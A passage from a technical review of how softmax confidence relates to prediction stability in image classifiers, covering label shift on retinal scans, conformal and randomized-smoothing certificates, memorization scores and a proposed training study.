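Training the output layer for longer did not change the gap, and fine-tuning every layer roughly halved it. The most informative control is the ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans, which had no ImageNet features but still had a gap of −0.206. At the epoch when its accuracy matched the frozen network's 0.620, its gap was −0.331, slightly worse than the frozen network's −0.308. Unsuitable features are therefore unlikely to fully explain the gap, although each of these matched comparisons uses one epoch per training run.

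The gap can't serve as a score for reliability, because a network can improve it simply by becoming less stable. In the table, fine-tuning improved MobileNetV2's gap by 0.158, but only 0.088 of that came from higher accuracy, and the other 0.070 came from lower consistency. The ResNet-18 trained from scratch was more accurate and more stable than the fine-tuned one, yet its gap was worse. Kalita and Singh recommend treating a large negative gap as a prompt to check how well the network recognises each class.

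### Rare classes and stable errors

That check points to the mix of classes, or class prior. In the OCTMNIST training set, 47.2% of scans are normal and 8.0% show drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. The test set contains equal numbers of all four classes. This kind of mismatch, called label shift, can make a network favour the classes that were common in training.

The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and the fine-tuned one recognised 33%. The wrong predictions for drusen were as stable as any others. On the validation scans, which have the same mix as the training data, the gap almost disappeared for the fine-tuned networks.

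A standard correction adds to each class's logit the logarithm of its share in the test set divided by its share in the training set. For drusen this is log(0.25/0.080), or 1.14, and for normal scans log(0.25/0.472), or −0.64. The correction therefore raises the drusen logit by 1.78 relative to the normal logit. If the normal logit was originally 1.5 higher than the drusen logit, the network predicted "normal" with a probability of 0.82, ignoring the other two classes. After the correction it predicts drusen. Such a scan can be far enough from the original boundary that mild changes never flip the prediction, even though that boundary is in the wrong place for the new mix of patients.

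Across all 33 OCTMNIST runs in these controls, the correction raised recognition of drusen from 14% to 53% and shrank the average gap from −0.264 to −0.162, or by about 40%. The correction requires the class shares of the test set, which a clinic may not know. When Kalita and Singh estimated the shares from unlabelled scans instead, the gap shrank only to −0.224, or by about 15%. The rest of the gap remains unexplained, and the frozen networks had a gap of about −0.10 to −0.13 even on the validation scans.

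To test whether label shift can cause stable errors, Kalita and Singh removed most of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set. They then trained the output layer of a frozen ResNet-18 on the remaining pictures and tested the network on the usual balanced test set.

| Birds and cats kept | Accuracy | Birds and cats recognised | Their label stability | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
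| 100% | 0.863 | 77% | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 0.821 | 48% | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 0.749 | 9% | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

With 2% of the pictures, the network misclassified 91% of the birds and cats, but their label stability had fallen only from 0.87 to 0.82. Correcting the class shares removed 80% of the increase in the gap. This is stronger evidence than the OCTMNIST result because only the number of pictures in two classes changed. It shows that label shift can produce stable errors. The correction also worked much better here, which suggests that the OCTMNIST result has a further cause.

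Label shift is common in medicine because the share of patients with a disease differs between hospitals. The chest X-ray and retinal tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues assembled both include it. Repeating a noise test at the new hospital would not reveal the problem, since the test only compares a network's predictions with and without noise.

Softmax confidence can also become less reliable when a network continues to learn after deployment. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied networks that update themselves on unlabelled test images, often by making their own predictions more decisive. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, such updates tripled the calibration error. In place of softmax confidence, Nam and colleagues used a form of stability, measured as the share of predictions that stayed the same when the researchers varied the mean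 and spread of each channel in the network's first layer. Their complete method reduced calibration error by 13 percentage points on average compared with conventional methods.

Repeated updates sometimes make a network collapse, so that its predictions no longer depend on what the image shows. Agreement between the altered versions then overstates the chance of being right, so Nam and colleagues multiply the raw share by a weight that lowers it. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) argues that training can settle on a biased signal, which is a similar problem.

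Networks can also make confident errors on clear pictures of familiar categories. Su and colleagues trained networks on some subtypes of each category and tested them on others, which is like teaching a network to recognize dogs from some breeds and testing it on different ones. For the ResNet-50 with 25 categories, accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, while average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Across four ImageNet and wildlife datasets, new subtypes lowered confidence by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 17.3 points for image corruption that reduced accuracy by the same amount.

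Su and colleagues did not measure stability, so it is unknown whether these errors would persist under blur or added noise. Many probably would, because blurring reveals an error caused by noise by removing some of that noise, and a clear photograph of an unfamiliar breed has none to remove.

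## Using confidence as a calibrated stand-in for a stability test

Softmax confidence alone cannot guarantee stability, because it doesn't measure how far noise moves a network's logits. But researchers can measure the effect of noise on a sample of images and use the results to set a threshold for new ones. A new prediction above the threshold doesn't need its own full noise test. Kalita and Singh apply this idea to the logit margin, and Zargarbashi and colleagues apply it to the predicted class's score on one noisy copy. Both methods have a mathematical guarantee, but it only limits their average failure rate over many images.

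### Conformal calibration

Suppose someone measures how far noise moves the logits for each of nine images and then receives a tenth image. If all ten come from the same source in random order, the tenth image's distance is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The chance that it is one of the two largest is therefore 2/10, whatever the distribution of the distances.

Conformal calibration uses this argument to set a threshold. It assumes only that the images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any sequence of values. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Images from a new camera are generally not exchangeable with images from the old one, and new images are not exchangeable with the network's training images, to which its weights were fitted. The network may be nonlinear, badly calibrated or inaccurate.

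### The no-flip certificate

A perturbation can change the predicted class only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the logit displacement. A margin larger than that rules out a flip, but nobody knows an image's displacements without running its altered copies through the network. Kalita and Singh therefore estimate how large displacements usually get from other images:

1. Take $n$ unlabelled calibration images and run each through the network together with its altered copies.
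2. For each image $i$, multiply the length of its longest logit displacement by √2 and call the result $R_i$.
3. Choose an error level $\beta$ and compute $m=\lceil (n+1)(1-\beta)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the $m$-th smallest $R_i$ as the threshold $\hat q$. If $m$ is larger than $n$, certify nothing.
5. Run each new image through the network once, without altered copies, and certify its prediction if the margin exceeds $\hat q$.

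The guarantee is

$$\Pr[\text{the prediction is certified and an altered copy flips it}]\le\beta$$

To prove it, suppose that the margin of a new image exceeds $\hat q$ and one of its altered copies flips the prediction. By the flip inequality, the image's value $R$ is at least its margin, so $R$ also exceeds $\hat q$ and is therefore larger than at least $m$ of the $n$ calibration values. Since the new image's $R$ is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, this happens with probability at most $(n+1-m)/(n+1)$, which is at most $\beta$ by the choice of $m$.

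Suppose nine calibration images have longest displacements of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 3.1. With β = 0.2, $m$ is 8, so the threshold is √2 times the eighth-smallest displacement, or 2.83. A new image with a margin of 3.4 passes, but one with a margin of 2.5 fails, even if its logits would barely change across its own altered copies. With β = 0.05, $m$ would be 10, more than the number of calibration images, so the method can't certify any image. That level requires at least 19 calibration images. Kalita and Singh used 1,000, which makes $m$ 951.

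A confidence above 0.944 guarantees a margin above this threshold of about 2.83 for any number of classes, because the runner-up's probability is then below 0.056. But some predictions with lower confidence also have a large enough margin. In a ten-class network, a winning logit of 3 and nine logits of 0 give a margin of 3 but a confidence of only 0.69. A threshold on the margin therefore certifies more predictions than the equivalent threshold on confidence.

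### Results in 84 runs

Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in their 84 runs with frozen convolutional networks and vision transformers, using the same six mild changes as before.

| Error level β | Predictions certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run | Accuracy if certified | Accuracy if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
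| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The failure rate stayed below β in every run at every level. Coverage, the share of predictions certified, varied widely. At the 5% level, coverage was 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, where margins were large relative to displacements.

The absence of violations is only a weak test of the theory, because the failure rates were so far below the limit. The method assumes that the longest of six displacements points in the worst possible direction, which it rarely does. Kalita and Singh also ran a stricter check by counting how often a new image's $R$ exceeds the threshold, whether or not any prediction flips. This rate was significantly above β in 6 of the 84 runs at each level, when chance alone would produce about 4, so the exchangeability assumption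 seems to hold reasonably well. The proof does not cover the OCTMNIST runs, because their calibration scans had a different mix of classes from the test scans, but those runs had no violations either.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits failures as a share of all images, not of certified predictions. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of predictions were certified, so a 5% limit would hold even if all of them flipped. At the average coverage of 23.2%, the limit would still allow about 22% of certified predictions to flip. The measured rate was roughly one in a thousand. This measurement, rather than the theorem, is therefore the main reason to trust a certified prediction.

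### Calibrating on flips instead of displacements

A simpler method would skip the displacements and count flips. One would lower the threshold on the margin as far as possible while keeping

$$\frac{1+\text{number of calibration images above the threshold that flip}}{n+1}\le\beta$$

The extra 1 in the numerator accounts for the possibility that the new image also fails. With 99 calibration images and β = 0.05, at most four images above the threshold may flip. This method is a case of conformal risk control, which extends conformal calibration to limit the average of any loss that never increases as the threshold rises.

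Calibrating on flips never gives a higher threshold than calibrating on displacements. At most $n-m$ calibration images have an $R_i$ above $\hat q$, and only those images can have a margin above $\hat q$ and still flip. So $\hat q$ always meets the condition, and the lowest threshold that meets it certifies at least as many predictions. However, more of the certified predictions may flip, because calibrating on flips uses up the allowed error rate, which calibrating on displacements leaves almost unused. If only 3% of images flip, calibrating on flips will usually certify every prediction at the 5% level. Someone who wants few flips among the certified predictions would have to choose a much smaller β.

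Kalita and Singh also used displacements to calculate an upper bound on the flip rate at a given margin. For a given kind of change, such as blur, the bound is the share of calibration images whose displacement times √2 is at least that margin, plus an allowance for sampling error. In 5,040 groups of images with similar margins, no observed flip rate exceeded its bound. But the bounds were loose, averaging 0.268 for the convolutional networks, about five times the observed rate of 0.054.

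### When the images change

A threshold calibrated on clean images is not guaranteed to hold on corrupted ones, because corruption can change both the margins and the displacements. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, the clean threshold certified only 0.02% to 0.8% of predictions, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% on clean images in the same runs. None of the certified predictions flipped, but this is only mildly reassuring because 0.8% of 1,000 images is just eight images.

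This test used frozen networks. A harder test would use the fully trained networks, which were very overconfident on noisy images. Their margins on those images might be large enough to exceed a threshold set on clean images. A user who notices that the images have changed can recalibrate on an unlabeled sample of the new ones.

### Randomized smoothing

The no-flip certificate covers a fixed list of mild changes. Randomized smoothing covers every change up to a certain size, including adversarial ones, but only for the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies. Suppose the winning class has probability $p_A$ at noise size σ. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the class's probability cannot fall below

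$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the worst possible network with the given $p_A$, whose decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's movement. The prediction stays the same as long as the bound is above one half, which gives the certified radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 requires a $p_A$ of 0.61, and a radius of 0.5 requires 0.84.

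The probability $p_A$ is difficult to estimate. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to find the most frequent class and 100,000 more to bound its probability, which took 110 seconds per image for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Using fewer copies limits the certifiable radius, even if the classifier assigns them all the same class. If it does so for $n$ copies, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/n}$. With σ = 0.5, the largest certifiable radius is then 0.0015 with 10 copies, 0.75 with 100 and 1.35 with 1,950.

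### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues replaced most of this sampling with a calibrated threshold on a cheap score, the proxy. Their main method works as follows:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images and note which ones it does not certify at the chosen radius.
2. Add one draw of noise to each calibration image and record the network's score for the predicted class.
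3. Choose the lowest threshold at which uncertified images pass rarely enough.
4. For a new image, take a majority vote over 50 noisy copies as the prediction. Then add one more draw of noise and approve the prediction if its class scores above the threshold.

The acceptable rate of false approvals on clean images depends on the radius, since an attacker may move the image to raise its score. Smoothing limits how much this can help, by the same formula as before with the sign of $d/\sigma$ reversed. To keep false approvals under attack below 5% with σ = 0.5, the rate on clean images must be below 2.7% for a radius of 0.14 and below 0.41% for a radius of 0.5. With 500 calibration images, at most 12 uncertified images may pass for the smaller radius and at most one for the larger. For a radius of 0.75, 500 images are too few even if no uncertified image passes, and the method would need about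 1,200 to approve anything.

The single noisy copy comes from earlier work on conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that includes the true one with a chosen probability. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, showed that one noisy pass can make such sets robust to attack. The resulting sets were smaller on average than those from methods that use around 100 passes per image. The key step is certifying the calibration procedure as a whole instead of each image's score.

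The table compares the proxy with full smoothing for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14.

| | Full smoothing | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions certified | 70.06% | 56.11% |
| Certified and correct | 56.08% | 48.53% |
| Passes to certify one image | 1,950 | 1 |
| Passes including the majority vote | 2,000 | 51 |

The proxy keeps four fifths of the coverage and cuts the total number of passes by a factor of 39. The figure of one pass excludes the 50 needed to choose the class. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image raises coverage to 72.35%, at an average of 829 passes. The 2.29 percentage points above full smoothing are predictions that the proxy approved but the full certificate would have refused. The saving shrinks at larger radii, where the proxy rejects more images.

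Only the clean image has to be exchangeable with the calibration images, so the guarantee also covers attacked versions of it. Kalita and Singh's certificate doesn't cover attacked images, and the attacks they studied raised confidence. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images, the proxy's average false-approval rate stayed below 1% at every attack size.

### How much the choice of score matters

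The proxy is close to ordinary confidence but is computed from a noisy copy of the image. Zargarbashi and colleagues call it a "trivial example" and don't compare it with any other score, so their experiments don't show how much a different score would change the results.

The guarantee holds for any score, but an uninformative score would approve few images. Full smoothing refused about 30% of the ImageNet images. If the score were random, about 30% of the images it approved would also be ones that full smoothing refused, so it could approve only about 9% of all images before that overlap exceeded 2.7% of the total. The actual score approved 56%, so it contains information about stability in these networks, which were trained on noisy images.

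In another experiment, which used a vision transformer with a denoiser in front and a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 37.5% of images and full smoothing certified 68.4%. Using 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image, without changing the score, raised the proxy's share to 49.8%. Cautious calibration therefore accounted for about 12 points of the 31-percentage-point gap, and a better score could recover at most the other 19.

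A variant that needs less computation calibrates directly on whether one draw of noise changes the predicted class of each calibration image, so it never needs the full certificate. For a new image, one noisy copy supplies both the prediction and the score, so the variant needs only one pass. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, it approved 39% at a radius of 0.12, compared with 45% for the main method, and about the same share at 0.25. But its guarantee applies to a prediction that depends on the noise draw, so running the same image twice may give two different classes.

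Two other methods use calibration or sampling for a similar purpose. Park and colleagues subtract a safety allowance from the vote share that their retrained network predicts, and compute the radius from the remainder. For example, with a hypothetical vote share of 0.90 and an allowance of 0.05, the radius at σ = 0.25 falls from 0.32 to 0.26. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, apply an existing robustness check to a sample of inputs and seek a guarantee that, with high probability, predictions above a given confidence have at least a given radius. The sample size they need does not depend on the number of input dimensions.

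### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for each image

With the usual settings, full smoothing guarantees for each image that the chance of random sampling producing too large a radius is at most 0.1%. The no-flip certificate and the proxy both limit only the average failure rate. If 4% of a company's photographs came from a damaged camera and all of them were false approvals, a 5% limit would still hold.

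Zargarbashi and colleagues found moderate differences of this kind between classes. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, the full certificate would have rejected 12% of the cats and deer that the proxy approved, but only 4% of the ships. A separate threshold for each class would even out these rates but require a larger calibration set. False approvals were also concentrated just above the threshold. They made up 10% to 11% of images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, but only 0.1% of the highest-scoring tenth of images. A much higher score therefore indicated greater safety, even though the guarantee is the same for all approved images.

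The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a small set can do worse than average by chance. In the same experiment, the share of images approved had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across random calibration sets of 50 images, and 4 points across sets of 500.

None of these methods certifies that a prediction is correct. On ImageNet, about 14% of the predictions accepted by the proxy were wrong, as were 20% of those certified by full smoothing. Kalita and Singh's certified predictions were more accurate because large margins tend to accompany correct answers. Their calibration uses no labels, so it cannot detect when a network is confidently and stably wrong about a rare disease.

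### Recalibrating during training

Kalita and Singh's threshold is measured in logits, which usually grow during training. Suppose every logit triples between two checkpoints and nothing else changes. The margins and displacements also triple, so recalibrating would triple the threshold and certify the same images. Keeping the old threshold would break the guarantee. In the invented example, where the threshold is 2.83, a prediction with a margin of 1.2 that flips under blur is not certified. After the tripling, its margin is 3.6, so the old threshold would certify it even though it still flips. If the logits shrank instead, the old threshold would be safe but would certify fewer images.

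Another problem with a confidence threshold is that, with more than two classes, rescaling the logits can change how images rank by confidence, though it never changes how they rank by margin. Even a recalibrated threshold may then select different images, although rescaling makes no prediction more or less stable.

Dividing each margin by the network's median margin would cancel a uniform change of scale, but not the changes training makes to the directions of the logit vectors and how strongly they respond to noise. A threshold therefore needs recalibrating at every checkpoint where it is used. Neither Kalita and Singh nor Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a threshold across checkpoints.

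Recalibrating the no-flip certificate takes 7,000 passes per checkpoint with 1,000 images and six altered copies of each. The main proxy method needs about a million, because it runs the full certificate on up to 500 images. The same calibration images can serve every checkpoint if the network never trains on them, and the guarantee then holds for each checkpoint separately. It does not hold for a checkpoint chosen because its threshold looks best on those images, so that checkpoint needs a fresh calibration set.

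## How a claim about confidence and stability is validated

A threshold on confidence can be a useful filter even if nobody knows why some predictions are more stable than others. Ren and colleagues make the stronger claim that escape noise is "decoupled" from training confidence and reflects how a network's hidden layers arrange images. One can test this by changing the training data in a way that should disturb that arrangement, by comparing escape noise with established scores for the same images, or by checking whether escape noise adds information once the confidence is known. Ren and colleagues ran the first two kinds of test but not the third.

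### Training on random labels

A random label is unrelated to its image, so a network can generally fit the label only by memorizing the image. When Ren and colleagues trained networks with growing shares of random labels, average escape noise fell steadily under activation noise but showed no consistent trend under input or weight noise. They found the decline under activation noise with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with two other combinations of dataset and architecture.

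*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) provides independent evidence that memorization happens in the hidden layers. An attempt to identify memorized images by retraining only the last layer of a network failed completely, although retraining the whole network worked.

The steady fall shows that random labels affect activation escape noise, but not which of their effects is responsible. Random labels lower test accuracy and may also change the typical size of the hidden activations, and a change in size would alter escape noise by itself.

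The average also does not show which images became less stable. If correctly labelled images have an escape noise of 0.3 and mislabelled ones 0.1, mislabelling half the images lowers the average from 0.3 to 0.2, even though no correctly labelled image has become less stable. A more precise test would compare mislabelled and correctly labelled images within one network, where both groups pass through the same layers.

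Softmax confidence identifies mislabelled training images very well. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, gave random labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked all the images by the softmax probability of the given label, averaged over training. More than 95% of the lowest-ranked quarter were images with altered labels. Escape noise would have to match or complement this result to be useful for the same task.

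Average confidence may be a worse guide than escape noise to how many labels are wrong. Kallel and colleagues trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled 9% or 40% of the images. With cross-entropy, confidence still levelled off within tens of epochs, and calibration error grew with the share of wrong labels. But Ren and colleagues don't report average confidence for their random-label networks, so their experiment can't show that escape noise detects something that average confidence doesn't.

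### What the experiment implies for input noise

Memorization may still change the decision boundaries in pixel space, despite the lack of a trend under input noise. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, searched for small changes to each image that would alter the network's prediction, shifting each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The search succeeded for a larger share of images in networks trained with more random labels.

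This search finds harmful changes that random noise rarely produces, so random labels could bring boundaries much closer to the images without consistently changing input escape noise.

Images whose predicted class never changes under noise drop out of the average, which may also distort it. If heavy input noise favours different classes in different networks, the excluded images will also differ between networks.

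The experiment therefore does not support the claim that stability under input noise shows how much a network has memorized. The result for activation noise also does not support claims about noisy cameras.

### Memorization and consistency scores

Another way to validate a stability measure is to compare it with a score computed by other means. Feldman and Zhang measure memorization by how much a network's success on an image depends on having trained on it. For image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the memorization score is

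$$\mathrm{mem}_i=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid i\text{ in training}]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i\mid i\text{ left out}]$$

where $h$ is a network trained with random starting weights. Suppose 98% of networks classify an unusual horse correctly if they trained on it, but only 15% do otherwise. Its score is 0.83. A typical horse might have a score of 0.03, because other horses teach the network to recognize it.

Computing this score directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images, so they could use every network to estimate every image's score. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, and by their error bound, each estimated score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.035.

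The consistency score, or C-score, is the probability that a network classifies an image correctly without having trained on it, averaged over training sets of different sizes. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks for each subset size, from 10% to 90% of the full training set. For ImageNet, they used only 70% subsets to save computation.

The C-score and the memorization score are not independent. In the memorization formula, the first term is close to 1 for a network that fits nearly all its training images, and the second term is a C-score for one training-set size. The C-score is therefore roughly one minus the memorization score, so agreement with both is little more evidence than agreement with one.

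Ren and colleagues found that activation escape noise correlated strongly with both scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Images with high C-scores kept their predicted class up to large noise sizes, while heavily memorized images lost it at much smaller ones. Stability under input noise showed similar trends, so it can distinguish regular images from irregular ones within a network, even though its average did not track the share of random labels between networks.

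These results come from plots that average over images with similar scores, which can make a weak relationship look very strong. For example, escape noise and C-score might have a correlation of 0.3 across 10,000 images. If the images were sorted by C-score into ten groups of 1,000, the correlation between the group averages would be about 0.99. A correlation across individual images would show how well escape noise predicts the C-score of a single image.

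Ren and colleagues also did not compare confidence with the same scores. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, using confidence averaged from the start of training to the current epoch. The rank correlation between the C-score and the average probability of the correct class peaked at about 0.9, and the correlation was only slightly weaker for ordinary softmax confidence. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) also uses confidence accumulated over training as a low-compute substitute for the memorization score.

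If escape noise and accumulated confidence both agreed strongly with the C-score, that would count against decoupling across images, because the two measures would also have to correlate with each other. If each had a correlation of 0.9 with the C-score, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.62. If the correlation for escape noise were only 0.7, the minimum would be 0.32.

Accumulated confidence requires a record of the whole training run. Jiang and colleagues found that confidence at a single epoch correlated less strongly with the C-score. Escape noise requires only the finished network, so it could be the better choice for someone without earlier checkpoints. Testing this would require computing the final confidence, the final margin and escape noise for the same images.

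Agreement with the memorization score is also weaker evidence of memorization than the score's name suggests. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how well networks could learn an arbitrary label for each image and found no correlation between this measure and the memorization score. It argues that the score measures generalization, because it depends on whether a network can classify an image it was not trained on. Escape noise may therefore indicate how typical an image is, but not how much the network has stored about it.

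Testing Ren and colleagues' claim about geometry would need another comparison, between escape noise and how densely other images surround each image. Jiang and colleagues measured this density using how closely images of the same class, and images of other classes, surround each image. It had almost no correlation with the C-score when measured in raw pixels, but a much higher correlation when measured in a network's last hidden layer, which persisted long after training had converged. If escape noise reflects the arrangement of hidden representations, it should correlate with the hidden-layer density even among images with similar margins.

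### Testing for added value

To see whether escape noise adds anything to confidence as a predictor of the C-score, one can calculate the partial correlation between escape noise and the C-score, controlling for confidence. Suppose escape noise has a correlation of 0.7 with the C-score and confidence has one of 0.8. If the correlation between escape noise and confidence is 0.60, the partial correlation is 0.46, so escape noise adds a good deal. If it is 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.06. The plot of escape noise against C-score could look the same in both cases.

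Late in training, rounding can give many training images a confidence of exactly 1, so the logit margin is a safer control than confidence. One can also sort images into ten groups by margin, as Kalita and Singh did to test displacements, and check whether escape noise still predicts the C-score within each group. This check does not assume linear relationships.

A measure designed for something else can turn out to follow confidence. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained small networks on MNIST with wrong labels and measured a complexity score that is low when the class probabilities are nearly equal or when one class has nearly all the probability. When at least 60% of the labels were wrong, the score peaked while the network was memorizing them. But average training confidence reached about 0.6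 at nearly the same epoch, so they could not tell whether the peak marked memorization or that level of confidence.

Baygorrea and Gomes wrote down ten hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before the main runs. The results supported five and did not support four, and one could not be tested. Kalita and Singh made five predictions before their experiments on attacked images and images from outside the training classes.

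| Prediction | Result according to Kalita and Singh |
|---|---|
| Consistency scores will beat confidence and margin at detecting attacked images and errors under attack | Confirmed |
| They will not beat two established detectors on house numbers | Confirmed |
| They will not beat confidence on CIFAR-100 images | Confirmed |
| No consistency-type score will beat confidence at finding errors on clean images | Failed in one respect |
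| The standard score will miss under-trained heads and heads with dropout, but at least one variant will expose them | Partly confirmed |

The prediction about clean images failed because averaging the outputs for flipped and shifted copies beat confidence. The result for house numbers is less clear than the table suggests, because the full consistency score lost to both detectors but the version that used only noise beat them. Kalita and Singh treat this as an unpredicted finding, but a stricter reader could call it a failed prediction, which is why a prediction should name the exact score it concerns.

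Kalita and Singh's 48 runs with frozen convolutional networks produced results for 48,000 images, but results from the same network are not fully independent, because they share that network's peculiarities. To account for this, Kalita and Singh used a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples with replacement at three levels: combinations of network and dataset, seeds within each combination, and images within each run. They repeated the resampling 500 times to see how much the results varied.

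The difference in AUROC between confidence and consistency averaged 0.057 across 16 combinations, with a standard deviation of 0.030. These figures alone give a 95% interval of about 0.042 to 0.072, almost the same as the bootstrap's 0.043 to 0.073. The precision of the average therefore depended mostly on the number of combinations, and testing more images per network would have done little to narrow the interval. The bootstrap interval also does not account for variation absent from the data, such as the effect of retraining the 14 fully trained networks.

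### A circular check

Passing a check that cannot fail is not evidence. One example is checking Kalita and Singh's flip inequality, which rules out a flip if the margin exceeds √2 times the length of the logit displacement.

If one measures this displacement for thousands of images and selects those whose margin is large enough, none of their predictions should flip, even in an untrained network with random weights, because the logits that define the displacement also determine whether the prediction flips. Finding no flips is therefore not strong evidence for the bound. Kalita and Singh ran this check and described it as only "an implementation test", because a flip would have revealed an error in their code or records.

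The conformal certificate avoids the problem by setting its threshold on different images from the ones it is tested on. A new image could pass and still have its prediction flip if its displacement were unusually large, so finding no violations in 84 runs is some evidence that the certificate holds.

Kalita and Singh also point out a bound that is useless for a different reason. If the logits change by at most $L$ per unit of distance and no perturbation is longer than $\varepsilon$, one can bound the flip probability of an image with margin $g$ by

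$$\min\left(1,\frac{2L\varepsilon}{g}\right)$$

This bound equals 1 for margins up to $2L\varepsilon$, so no experiment could contradict it there. For larger margins the bound is below 1, but a simpler argument already shows that the flip probability is zero.

The claim that logit scaling does not drive escape noise has a similar weakness, because for the output layer it is true by construction.

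### A study of confidence and stability over training

A study of both quantities across epochs could address most of these problems. The following settings would make it affordable.

| Part of the study | Setting |
|---|---|
| Network and data | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained from scratch for 100 epochs on Ren and colleagues' schedule |
| Seeds | 5, each with new starting weights and a new order of images |
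| Checkpoints | Epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35, 50, 55, 65, 80, 85 and 100 |
| Images | 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images, the same at every checkpoint |
| Noise | Input noise, activation noise of fixed size, and activation noise scaled to each layer's typical activation |
| Noise sizes and trials | 10 sizes for each kind of noise, with 200 trials per image and size |

The study would require 720 million noisy passes. Han and colleagues ran 500,000 in about 20 minutes on one GPU, and at that speed the study would take about 20 days. Larger batches or more GPUs would shorten that time. Between checkpoints, Han and colleagues' MMSE estimator could track stability under input noise with much less compute.

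Arpit and colleagues found that, during training, the share of validation images near a decision boundary rose and then levelled off, while the share of training images near one rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to cross-entropy, which keeps pushing training images away from the boundary even after the network classifies them correctly. Averaging over training and validation images together could produce a flat curve that describes neither.

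*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that fit the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on new ones. A result from one network's predictions on test images may therefore not hold for a network trained with a different seed.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would calculate the rank correlation across images between margin and stability, and between confidence and stability, separately for each seed, kind of noise and set of images. Estimating escape noise twice with different noise draws would show how much sampling error weakens these correlations. If the two estimates correlate at only 0.8, even a perfect predictor of escape noise could not be expected to correlate above about 0.89 with either.

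**Logit scale.** At each checkpoint, the researchers would triple the output layer's weights and biases and repeat some trials with the same noise draws. Escape noise should stay the same apart from rare rounding errors, so any other change would reveal a bug. They would also calculate a temperature-adjusted confidence by dividing the logits at each checkpoint by their median margin. Choosing the temperature from labelled images would be less suitable because it pulls average confidence towards accuracy, so confidence would rise as the network improves. Baygorrea and Gomes stored the logits, so any temperature can be applied after training.

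The correlation between confidence and stability across all images can change just because the network's accuracy changes, since correct predictions tend to be both more confident and more stable than wrong ones. Suppose the two measures are uncorrelated within each group, but the groups' averages differ by two within-group standard deviations on both. The overall correlation is then 0.50 when the network is right half the time and 0.16 when it is right 95% of the time. Calculating the correlation among correct predictions alone avoids this problem.

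Dropping images that never escape could hide a rise in stability. Suppose that at an early checkpoint, half the images escape at noise size 0.2 and the other half at 0.4. Later, the first half escape at 0.3 and the rest are still stable at 0.5, the largest size tested. The average over images that escape is 0.3 both times, although every image became more stable. The researchers should therefore report the share of images that never escape and rank those images as tied for the most stable. They should also report stability at a few fixed noise sizes, which is defined for every image.

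A second set of five networks, trained with 20% of the labels deliberately made wrong, would help test whether stability reflects memorization. If it does, mislabelled and correctly labelled images with similar margins should differ in stability once the network has fitted the wrong labels. The wrong labels should come from the nine other classes, because a label drawn at random from all ten would be correct one time in ten.

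This comparison also needs a negative control, a case where no effect should appear. Baygorrea and Gomes drew new wrong labels for test images after training, and their measure of memorization stayed near zero for these labels, as it should. In the study proposed here, the researchers could mark a random 20% of the correctly labelled images and check that they are no more or less stable than the rest.

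### Why correlating epoch averages misleads

A correlation between average confidence and average escape noise over the epochs is weak evidence that the two are related, because any two series that rise throughout training will have a high correlation. For example, if one series rises in proportion to the epoch number and the other in proportion to its logarithm, their correlation over 100 epochs is 0.90 and their rank correlation is 1, even if they are unrelated.

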